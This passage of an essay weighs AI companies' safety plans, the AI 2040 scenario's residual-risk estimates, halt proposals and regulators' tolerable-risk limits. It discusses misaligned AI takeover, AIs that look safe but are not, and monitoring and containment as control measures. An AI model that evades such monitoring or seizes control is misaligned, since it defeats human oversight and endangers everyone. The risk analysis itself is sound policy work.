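If the eight conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, the plan would fail more often than not, even though every step looks safe. But the conditions are unlikely to be independent. A sudden jump in ability would break the first condition, and it would probably also leave too little time for safeguards and make the tests out of date. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a jump that breaks all eight, and any other failures are independent. If each condition still has a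 90 percent chance of holding overall, the chance that all of them hold rises to 0.95 × (0.9 ÷ 0.95)⁸, or about 62 percent, because more of the failures happen together.

Fallback options also help. If the conditions are independent and each has a backup that works half the time when the condition fails, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and the whole plan about 66 percent of the time.

| Eight conditions, each 90 percent likely to hold | Chance that the plan works |
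|---|---|
| No two ever fail together | 20% |
| Independent | 43% |
| Half of each condition's failures come from one shared cause | 62% |
| Independent, each with a backup that works half the time | 66% |
| All hold or fail together | 90% |

A plan that needs several conditions to hold is more likely to succeed if those conditions tend to fail together, but a backup is useless if it fails whenever the safeguard it backs up does. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together let through one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same attacks. Hobbhahn saw this problem in his own plan, which he described as mostly stacking different measures and hoping. He wanted experiments to find out which measures fail together.

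Dickens asks for "breadth-first" plans, in which one action works if a certain condition holds and another works even if it doesn't. The fifth condition on his list already has this breadth, since any one of three things will satisfy it. Hobbhahn's plan has some too. If models' reasoning stops being readable, containment becomes the main defense and monitoring the backup. Companies may need to make that switch soon. Monitoring of written reasoning is gradually becoming less effective, according to *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

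Advocates of a halt can use the argument about conditions to support their own position. Dickens points to a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that favors building the means to halt AI development, and on his reading this strategy depends on the fewest conditions of the four they consider. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a pause makes sense however fast AI is advancing, while strategies that track the latest model have to change with every release. But counting conditions can mislead. If a halt depended only on an agreement between the United States and China, and that agreement had a 10 percent chance, the halt would be less likely to succeed than a plan with eight conditions at 90 percent each. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to the chance that all of them hold, which is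 what matters.

A plan's fragility does not make it safer to have no plan. A company without a written plan still depends on AI improving at a manageable pace and on its tests catching dangerous abilities, and may not realize it.

### Does Google DeepMind have a plan?

People who worry about AI often say that every company's safety plan is to have AI do its alignment research for it. Shah disputed this on behalf of Google DeepMind. He said AI would help with the research much as new employees do, and nobody would describe his plan as hiring people and having them do the work. A commenter then asked whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah replied that it didn't make sense to have a plan in the sense safety researchers usually mean. His own approach was closer to repeatedly forecasting abilities and risks some way ahead and working out how to deal with them.

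The commenter acknowledged that there might be good arguments for this, but thought that DeepMind should then say loudly, inside and outside the company, that it had no plan or roadmap for superintelligence. Its leaders could then work on getting one, or use the admission to help calm the race. The commenter also offered ten-to-one odds that projects such as the Apollo program had an early roadmap of the core problems and some solutions to try. Shah answered that by this standard DeepMind's paper was a plan.

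Another commenter set a higher standard, arguing that a plan should say how likely each line of research is to fail, what the company would do in that case, and whether it would by then be too late to aim for a pause. Shah agreed that the paper did not do this and said that he almost never called it a plan. He thought that saying DeepMind had no plan would be misleading but not wrong. He added that plans outside the field don't usually meet this standard either, and doubted that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, said what should happen if the United Nations became deadlocked. The commenter checked and found that it didn't, but replied that the result would obviously have been a return to the nuclear arms race. By contrast, the commenter had little idea what DeepMind would do if a main line of research failed.

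Much of this disagreement is about a word, but the commenter's question matters whatever DeepMind calls its paper. The public needs to know what a company will do when something fails before it can judge whether to let the company proceed. Shah's relative calm fits his view of the danger. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he described catastrophic misalignment as plausible but unlikely and expected problems to be visible in advance. He thought the harder part was getting safety work done inside a company with many competing demands. Dealing with problems in turn is sensible if they arrive with warning, but if they don't, there may be no second chance to fix them.

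### An honest admission or a weak plan

Suppose a company could publish either a weak plan for superintelligence or a one-sentence admission that it has none. A minister or a voter would probably learn more from the admission, because nobody could mistake it for reassurance. The weak plan would be more useful inside the company, because engineers would at least know what to build. Critics could also check whether they had built it.

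In a September 2026 post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *An Alien Mind* sums up Pachocki's essay as a warning that superintelligence is coming soon and that no one knows how to build it safely. Pachocki wanted faster work on alignment and slower growth in capabilities, but neither his company nor Anthropic stopped building.

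Admitting ignorance can even become an excuse to continue. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 advertisement by the oil company Mobil, which both stressed how much scientists did not yet know.

A company can publish a safety plan without making the risk seem normal. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* suggests that every AI company should open its plan by saying that the plan is frighteningly risky, that the company would support a global halt, and that until there is one it will follow the least bad plan it has. The essay argues that companies that hide the difficulty help create the situation they complain about, in which nobody else takes the risk seriously and careful developers feel forced to race.

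Publishing a plan together with an admission that the risk is unacceptable looks better than publishing either alone. It keeps whatever protection the plan offers, and it makes it harder for readers to take the company's decision to go ahead as a sign that the risk is tolerable. But a disclaimer is easy to write, and a company could print one at the top of every plan without slowing down. It would be more convincing if the company also published the evidence that would make it stop, which Hobbhahn wanted its leaders to agree on in advance.

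## AI 2040: the risk its authors expect even if their plans are followed

Hobbhahn did not say how much risk his plan would leave. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a far more ambitious plan that did include numerical estimates of the remaining risk. It is a detailed story about how governments might bring the development of superintelligence under control. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen instead. The group calls the course it recommends, Plan A, the least bad plan it knows of.

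In the story, AI companies are on track to build superintelligence in 2030. The United States and China agree to stop them from letting AI systems rapidly design their own successors. The two governments find about 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026) and gather them in data centers that both can inspect. Companies must publish how they train their models, but their customers' conversations stay private. Each country regulates its own companies, but everyone can see what the others are doing.

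AI then improves at roughly the pace of recent decades until the mid-2030s, when the countries pause development once AI is about as good as the top human experts in nearly every profession. Vast numbers of these AIs help work out how to align smarter ones, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue. Change would still feel fast to the people living through it, because the economy roughly doubles every year and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs.

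Plan A is much more than a minimal safety plan, since governments have to slow the race first. It is less than a halt, because companies keep building more powerful AI. AI 2040 compares it with four other plans, lettered in roughly the same order as Greenblatt's. Under Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States adds safeguards but slows down by no more than a few months, so that China cannot overtake it. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects, and Plan S is a shutdown.

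### Russian roulette with everyone

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded at the end of July, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and the chance of total catastrophe even if it does at about 15 percent. He was recalling the 15 percent figure as the team's, and added that different people have different answers. "Total catastrophe" may cover more than AI takeover, since the authors also worry about dictatorship and a third world war.

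He said that, even by the authors' own estimates, Plan A is "like playing Russian roulette with everyone". Those estimates are close to the odds of dying in Russian roulette, which are about 17 percent with one bullet in six chambers. Kokotajlo said he would love a plan with fewer ways to go wrong, and he asked other researchers to help find one.

Much risk remains even though the pause can last until alignment is solved, because somebody has to judge whether researchers have solved it and could get it wrong. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve AIs that look safe but aren't, most probably in the first years of the deal, while the regulators are still learning. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan, and the race resumes.

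The team has also rehearsed the plan in about ten role-playing games in which the United States and China start out wanting such a deal. These went much better on average than about ninety games that started with a race. But Kokotajlo recalled roughly two in which the players restricted computing power without making research transparent, a new American administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Ten games are too few to confirm an estimate of 15 percent, especially since the players' assumptions affect the outcomes.

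The claim about residual risk still holds. A 15 percent risk is within the range that Shlegeris called totally unacceptable, and far above what nuclear or aviation regulators would allow. But Shlegeris was objecting to companies imposing such a risk by themselves, whereas under Plan A governments would decide, with the evidence open to the public. That is an improvement, but most of humanity would still have little say. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes the other countries in the deal as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

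The evidence on normalization is mixed. Kokotajlo's remark about Russian roulette is clearly not reassuring. But Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives no estimate of the remaining risk in his introduction, though the authors expect about a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe if everyone adopts their plan. He explains why uncontrolled AI would be dangerous, but he also calls Plan A "our best hope to do something actually good" and describes cures for cancer by 2035 and the end of poverty within a decade. His introduction probably reached many people who will never read the full scenario.

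Kokotajlo dislikes the kind of reasoning behind the normalization claim. When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, worried about a tool that would limit what a government could learn from the data it collects on its citizens, he considered whether the tool might make officials feel freer to collect more. He replied that it is generally a poor argument to say that partly solving a problem will embolden people to do more of the bad thing. If he is right, critics of minimal plans have a weak case too. But whether a partial solution emboldens people is a question of fact, and the answer may vary by case.

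### Most of the danger lies outside the plan

Since the authors think Plan A probably won't happen, the overall risk depends mostly on how dangerous the world would be without it.

Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on humanity under current conditions. That suggests a risk of at least 50 percent without Plan A, but this estimate is rough because a future without the plan might include a shutdown or some other deal. The table also includes a lower value, for readers less worried than he is, and two higher ones.

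| Risk without Plan A | Overall risk if Plan A has a 5% chance | Overall risk if Plan A has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 27% |
| 50% | 48% | 43% |
| 70% | 67% | 59% |
| 90% | 86% | 75% |

In the second row with a 20 percent chance of the plan, futures with Plan A contribute 0.20 × 15, or 3 percentage points, and futures without it contribute 0.80 × 50, or 40 points. The total risk is 43 percent, so quoting 15 percent as the team's forecast understates the risk it expects by a factor of nearly three.

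By the same numbers, making Plan A more likely to be adopted could reduce the overall risk more than improving the plan would. If the plan's own risk fell from 15 percent to 5, the overall risk would drop by only 2 points, from 43 percent to 41. Raising the chance that governments adopt the original plan from 20 percent to 30 would lower it by 3.5 points. So the authors could accept every criticism of the 15 percent figure and still think persuading governments is more urgent than perfecting the plan. But even if governments were certain to adopt the original plan, the risk would still be 15 percent.

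Persuading both governments will be hard. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features most likely to attract Beijing, access to American methods and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the ones Washington would reject. If the United States insisted on keeping a decisive lead, China would see the agreement as containment. Kokotajlo admits that any major deal with China seems unlikely, but answers that people in Washington know what is politically possible now and are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. In several of the team's games, governments that had been racing suddenly agreed to unplug their data centers, usually too late.

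### Plan C: a recommended plan that may well fail

A draft roadmap that accompanies the scenario covers what a careful company should do if no deal comes. In its version of Plan C, one responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders would make real sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months. But they lean toward going ahead, and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their odds of winning.

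The drafters write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". They give no probability, and the most likely of several outcomes can be less than 50 percent likely. It is still a startling thing to write about a plan they recommend for a company in this position. They describe their text as very rough research notes, and they expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice.

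AI 2040 recommends this because the company's competitors would not wait. Under Plan A, the pause continues if regulators refuse to approve a dangerous system, but under Plan C, somebody less careful may overtake the company within a year if it refuses to go ahead. The company therefore has to compare the danger of its own AI with the danger from everyone else's. AI 2040 recommends that the company use most of its lead on a pause when its AIs are most useful for safety research, and then let those AIs manage the development of their successors. It admits that the company would have too few resources to make this very safe and might never find out how large the risk was.

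A surgeon may recommend an operation that most patients don't survive if patients who refuse it nearly always die. A company in the lead has a weaker justification for taking such a risk, because it has helped to set the pace of the race, whereas the surgeon did not cause the tumor.

The roadmap is also some evidence against the lost-halt claim. The drafters want the company to spend part of its effort on making a better plan possible, for instance by developing ways to verify international agreements and by demonstrating the dangers to governments, so it would be trying to end the race while planning for it. Other entries in the notes are more disturbing. The drafters discuss weapons that could destroy data centers, and acknowledge that developing them would be dangerous. They also list four ways the world might still avoid misaligned superintelligence after the AIs are in charge. One is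 for the leading company to sabotage its competitors, or even take over the world. A critic could fairly cite that list as a sign of normalization.

### Letting a competitor win

If a company decides that alignment is too hard for any of this to work, one alternative in the roadmap is "self-immolation", in which the company stops making its AI more powerful and lets a competitor overtake it. It then puts all its people and computing power into safety, and offers the results to whichever company gets to superintelligence first. Giving up the lead would be such a large sacrifice that governments and competitors would also have good reason to believe the company's warnings.

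AI 2040 raises the obvious objection that a less careful competitor might not use the safety methods properly, but warns that a leading company would find this very convenient to believe. According to AI 2040, it is quite unlikely that any company would choose to sacrifice itself, since chief executives want to stay ahead.

AI 2040 also says that people may look back on self-immolation as the obviously right choice. It compares this to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though the Nazis would have replaced anyone who refused.

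This comparison undermines the reasoning behind the rest of Plan C, in which a company goes ahead because someone worse would otherwise do so. If being replaceable doesn't excuse a person for taking part in mass murder, it may not excuse a company for taking part in a race that it expects to end in takeover. This is the complicity claim, and AI 2040 makes it while also setting out a plan for racing.

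The two cases differ, though. The Nazis meant to kill their victims, whereas nobody running the company wants an AI takeover. And a person who refused and was replaced did not make the victims' situation worse, but a company that really is more careful than its competitors might make a catastrophe more likely by dropping out. Whether it should drop out therefore depends largely on how much safer it is than the company that would overtake it. Its leaders are badly placed to judge this, since they have every reason to think well of themselves.

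### The argument for a shutdown

Kokotajlo considers Plan S much more reasonable than Plan C or Plan D. Under AI 2040's version of Plan S, companies may keep running their existing AI models but may not create new ones. He thinks the existing models alone would bring changes comparable to the internet's over the next twenty years, because businesses have barely begun to explore what these models can do. A shutdown would therefore sacrifice fewer benefits than its opponents tend to assume, at least in the near term.

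Some halt advocates think Plan A would hardly reduce the danger. One of them, in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argued that rules for giant data centers miss the main problem. If researchers can still share ideas freely, somebody may discover a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and inspecting data centers would then be of little use. Instead of Plan A's transparency, the commenter wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading new findings, and preferred to close the AI companies altogether once that became politically possible.

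This commenter put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98 percent if the leading companies kept making regular progress in anything like the way they have so far. At that level of risk, regulatory oversight makes little difference. The commenter admitted to only skimming the scenario, but a closer reading might not have settled the disagreement, which is about whether companies like these can ever do such research safely.

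A reply from the scenario's side warned that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge companies' safety claims, but its writer was open to them if there were political will and a way to reduce that harm. Another reply pointed out that Plan A does include serious attempts to slow the discovery of new methods. Compulsory publication may help with this, because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its competitors get for free.

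Someone else asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both had an extremely efficient method that nobody else knew about, so that each could secretly break the agreement. The halt advocate put the probability that human extinction would still follow within three years at 95 percent, and hoped mainly that a delay would leave time for some miracle. The authors' side did not try to change the halt advocate's mind. One reply called the position reasonable and said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

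Critics also object that Plan A lets the world's supply of AI chips keep growing. If the deal collapsed in 2033, companies would have far more computing power than when it began. Kokotajlo thinks a race that would once have taken a year might then take a month. Tom Davidson would rather restrict the growth of computing power and let the software improve.

AI 2040 responds by proposing to make the new chips easy to destroy. Each country could hold a code without which the other's chips stop working. Or the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them with less danger of starting a world war. AI 2040 favors more chips over better software because a government can destroy a chip but cannot make people forget a method. The extra computing power could also be used for safer kinds of AI that are less efficient.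 Kokotajlo still calls Davidson's version very reasonable and concedes that governments might be too timid to destroy the chips when the time came.

Another commenter asked why governments willing to adopt Plan A would not dismantle the chip industry instead. They could destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that print the most advanced chips, and disperse the engineers who know how to build them. If the agreement later collapsed, restarting the race would take ten to twenty years.

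This commenter also doubted that regulators could control the spread of ideas, and wrote a short satire to show why. In it, an Indian company quietly makes its model smarter. The American agency that should investigate has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data center that harms fish. By the time the president hears about the problem, companies in several countries have copied the technique. The commenter trusted governments much more to control physical objects such as factories.

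One AI 2040 author thought dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but said that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain more power in a world that had given up advanced computing. By 2040 the project might be close to automating AI research while official negotiations dragged on. The author did not think the outcome was obvious. A commenter replied that spies would probably discover such a project, and that governments that had already blown up their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

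### How long an agreement can last

AI 2040 prefers Plan A mainly because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. If a shutdown collapsed after a long standstill, the race would resume with little gained, whereas under Plan A researchers would have spent the time working on alignment. Astral Codex Ten mentions the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades and ended in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. AI 2040 also calculates that a secret project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than a decade to become decisive, which is another reason not to wait fifty years.

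Advocates of a halt can point to agreements that have lasted longer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* cites the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, though it does not claim that these precedents make a treaty on superintelligence a normal thing to ask for. The nuclear treaty has been in force since 1970. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after signing the ban, so a treaty can stay in force while a member violates it.

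Suppose a shutdown removes all the risk if it lasts until people know how to build superintelligence safely, but leaves a 50 percent risk if it collapses first. It would then need more than a 70 percent chance of lasting to be safer than Plan A, which has a 15 percent risk. If a renewed race carried a 90 percent risk, the shutdown would need more than about an 83 percent chance of lasting. Dismantling the chip industry might make a shutdown more likely to last, since a government that changed its mind could not start racing again for years.

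What people would do with the time also matters. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the industry hoped the next hundred years might bring as much progress toward peace and democracy as Europe has made since 1926. Another commenter hoped to use genetic methods to make people more intelligent, and so better at solving alignment. An author doubted this would help, because many of the people now racing at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent.

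Kokotajlo said he would see a strong argument for something more like Plan S if he became convinced that countries could make stable agreements lasting decades. At least one contributor to the scenario already leans that way. This member of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, worked on it for many months but would prefer either a shutdown of more than 25 years or a version of Plan A that restricts chips instead of software. The contributor still called the scenario a tremendous contribution, because working out one plan in such detail had exposed many questions that any plan must answer.

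People can evidently work on a plan for continued development without giving up on a halt. But Plan S is less detailed than Plan A, and its story has no clear ending. This matters if, as Alexander argues, citing the economist Milton Friedman, real change comes in a crisis and the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Officials who wanted a halt in such a crisis could start from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which contains sample wording for an international ban on building superintelligence. But if they wanted a year-by-year account of what to do after that decision, they would find much more about Plan A than about Plan S.

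## What nuclear power, aviation and workplace safety treat as acceptable risk

AI 2040 puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments carry out its plan. Critics of minimal plans can fairly reply that no regulator would let a power station or an airline impose a risk anywhere close to that. But regulators set limits on different things, and most of these are guidelines rather than strict legal limits.

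### One in 10,000 for a damaged reactor core

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year of reactor operation. Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. The NRC's August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes how the agency arrived at this benchmark.

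Nuclear regulators had no way to estimate a reactor's risk in numbers until a study in 1975, so they assumed bad accidents would happen and built in large safety margins. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an advisory committee proposed trial limits, some of them based on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so the committee suggested that nuclear power should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two.

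The final policy, from 1986, compares the risk from a plant with the risks its neighbors already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying from cancer. The Commission wanted the added risk to be so small that people living near a plant would have no special concern. After a trial period, the Commission left the core-damage figure out of this policy, then brought it back in 1990 as a benchmark for accident prevention.

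Core damage need not harm the public, because a containment building should keep the radioactive material in. The Commission also wanted large releases to happen less than once in a million years of operation, but its staff gave up in 1993 after years of trying to define a large release. The Commission thought risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, so it judges individual plants mainly by whether they follow its detailed regulations. NRC guidance on changing a plant's licensed design also warns against relying on risk estimates alone, since a plant may fail in ways nobody foresaw.

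### One in a billion flight hours

Airliner certification uses a much smaller number. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A catastrophic failure condition is a system failure that would kill several people and normally destroy the airplane.

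British regulators worked this out for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight hour and roughly estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the airplane's systems. This gave a limit of 1 in 10 million for all system failures together. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

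1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure therefore applies to one type of failure, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. A design that meets the figure must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Where nobody can work out a sensible probability, the FAA doesn't use one. For some cabin evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

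### One in 10,000 a year for the British public

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets the upper limit on a person's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed to the risk for the benefit of society as a whole. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE would rule out an activity above the upper limit whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, requires companies to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost.

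These limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk, and that people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on the case of Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the danger from industrial installations was just tolerable after improvements. HSE says people should interpret all these figures with common sense, and that the limits on individual risk rarely matter in practice because most industries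 do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

| Regulator | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | damage to a reactor's core |
| FAA | about 1 in a billion per flight hour | one type of catastrophic system failure |
| HSE | 1 in 1,000 a year | the death of a given worker |
| HSE | 1 in 10,000 a year | the death of a given member of the public |
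| HSE | 1 in 5,000 a year | an accident at one site that kills 50 or more |

These limits partly reflect risks that society had already come to accept, rather than moral principles alone. The aviation figure starts from the accident rate of the 1960s, and the limit for 50 deaths starts from a danger that people on the Thames were already living with. If a future regulator set a limit for AI in the same way, starting from what the companies were already doing, the limit might be very lenient.

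### The 15 percent as a yearly risk

To compare AI 2040's estimate with a yearly limit, one can ask what constant yearly risk would add up to it. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a collection of charts about possible AI futures, uses the standard formula, in which P is the total risk, p the yearly risk and n the number of years:

1 − P = (1 − p)ⁿ

A total risk of 15 percent over the 14 years to 2040 works out to about 1.2 percent a year, more than a hundred times HSE's limit for the public. To stay within that limit, the total risk would have to be below 0.14 percent.

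The same calculation works for other estimates that specify a date. Globaia applies it to estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38 percent. The table also includes the overall risk of about 1 percent that Shlegeris suggested in 2023 as a target, spread over ten years for illustration.

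| Estimate or target | Total risk | Years | Yearly risk | Compared with 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040, if Plan A happens | 15% | 14 | 1.2% | 115 times |
| Shlegeris's target | 1% | 10 | 0.1% | 10 times |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 75 | 0.04% | 4 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 75 | 0.005% | half |

Of the limits above, HSE's limit for the public is the most comparable to the risk of an AI catastrophe, because it concerns a person's chance of dying. If a catastrophe killed everyone, each person's chance of dying in it would equal the chance of the catastrophe. If it killed half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses a takeover would, each person's yearly risk of death would be about 0.6 percent, still more than fifty times the limit. The comparison with core damage is less close, because most people would survive a reactor accident even if the containment failed.

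Spreading the risk evenly is also artificial, because Kokotajlo expects the first years of Plan A to be the most dangerous, whereas a dam is about as dangerous one year as the next. If the arrival of superintelligence goes well, much of the danger may be over, but a chemical plant's neighbors face its risk for as long as it operates. It may be fairer to compare the 15 percent with the risk that HSE would tolerate over a lifetime. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.75 percent over 75 years, so even on this generous comparison, AI 2040's figure is twenty times the tolerable risk.

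### When everyone is at risk

HSE's limit on the risk to an individual is the same whether a hazard threatens one village or the whole species. There are good reasons to be stricter about hazards that threaten the species. The survivors of an ordinary disaster can rebuild and change the rules, as American regulators changed theirs after Three Mile Island. Human extinction would leave nobody to do this, and there would be no future generations.

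Regulators already give extra weight to large accidents. The NRC's advisory committee proposed counting many early deaths in one rare accident as somewhat worse than the same number spread over many small ones. HSE thinks society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

It is hard to say how much stricter the limit should be. If an accident that killed ten times as many people had to be ten times as rare, HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths would become 1 in 800 billion a year for an event that killed 8 billion people. No engineer could show that any technology was that safe, and HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so the calculation doesn't give a usable limit for AI. It does suggest that 1 in 10,000 is too lenient.

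### Häggström on tolerable risk and consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Most people would say no. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, argues that an AI company deciding whether to release a more powerful model has an even stronger duty to hold back. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but the company would be risking 8 billion lives instead of four, without a reliable estimate of the danger and without asking the people at risk.

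Häggström accepts that some risk of extinction must be small enough to ignore, but he doesn't say how small. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He thinks the present risk is a double-digit percentage, which he considers far too high. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

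The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development. His own is 2 percent. He reasons that humanity faces other threats to its survival and that AI might help with them.

Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent. Aaronson meant his 2 percent to cover AI development as a whole, but a company that assesses one model at a time could easily apply it separately to each, as could a government that assesses one company at a time. HSE avoids this mistake by assessing all of a company's chemical plants and storage units at an industrial site together.

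Consent is harder to apply to AI than to a taxi ride. A patient can refuse medical treatment, but if everyone had the same right over large engineering projects, one person could veto a power station, and hardly any would be built. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, which would require election campaigns centered on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it.

Nuclear power and industrial safety have had something like a public process for accepting risk, though an imperfect one. Parliament discussed the reports on Canvey Island, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried out its safety goals for two years before adopting a final version. But a country that votes to accept a chemical plant mostly endangers its own citizens. If Americans voted to accept a 15 percent risk from superintelligence, they would also accept it for people in Nigeria and Brazil, who would have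 no vote.

### Numerical limits for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that AI companies set risk thresholds, as other industries do. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. AI companies had mostly set capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, that a model may not have unless the company adds safeguards.

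Koessler and colleagues recommended setting limits on both risk and AI abilities. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would exceed that level and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. In everyday decisions it would rely mainly on the ability limits, because abilities are easier to test than the probability of a disaster. They thought a risk limit set in advance would make it harder for companies to talk themselves into accepting whatever risk they found. But it would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the figure that NASA's managers believed before Challenger shows how low an estimate can go. They thought regulators would be the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

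Two years later, little of this had happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies still mostly use capability thresholds, and that many increasingly rely on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, though they don't agree on the baseline. Marginal risk makes sense if a model only repeats what is in any library. But if a company compares its new model with models its competitors have already released, a dangerous model may seem to add almost nothing, and its release then raises the baseline for the next one. Diane Vaughan described a similar drift toward accepting more risk at NASA.

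*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's policy a zero on whether it states in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate. The policy also scored zero on whether the company consults the public or asks regulators for guidance on setting that level.

Lawmakers have also been cautious about using probabilities. Companies that follow the European Union's 2025 code of practice for the most capable models define levels of risk by what a model can do, and can choose whether to add probability estimates. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. HSE's criterion for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths but, unlike California's law, limits how often such an accident may happen.

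### Personal judgments and failure statistics

The best argument against numerical limits for AI is that nobody can measure the risk. Estimates such as AI 2040's 15 percent are personal judgments. Core meltdowns are also rare, but engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve fails and calculate how such failures might combine. Nobody has a comparable list of the failures that could lead to an AI takeover, or knows how often each would happen.

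Regulators don't allow an activity just because they can't calculate its risk. When the FAA can't calculate a probability, it asks for specific protections, and AI regulators could do the same. They could also borrow the FAA's rule against single failures by requiring companies to show that one misaligned model could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

The uncertainty also doesn't help AI 2040 much, because its estimate would have to be more than a hundred times too high for the plan to meet HSE's limit. The superforecasters' estimate was that low, but they made it in 2022, before much of the recent progress in AI, and it is still half of a limit meant for local hazards.

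### Bostrom's case for accepting more risk

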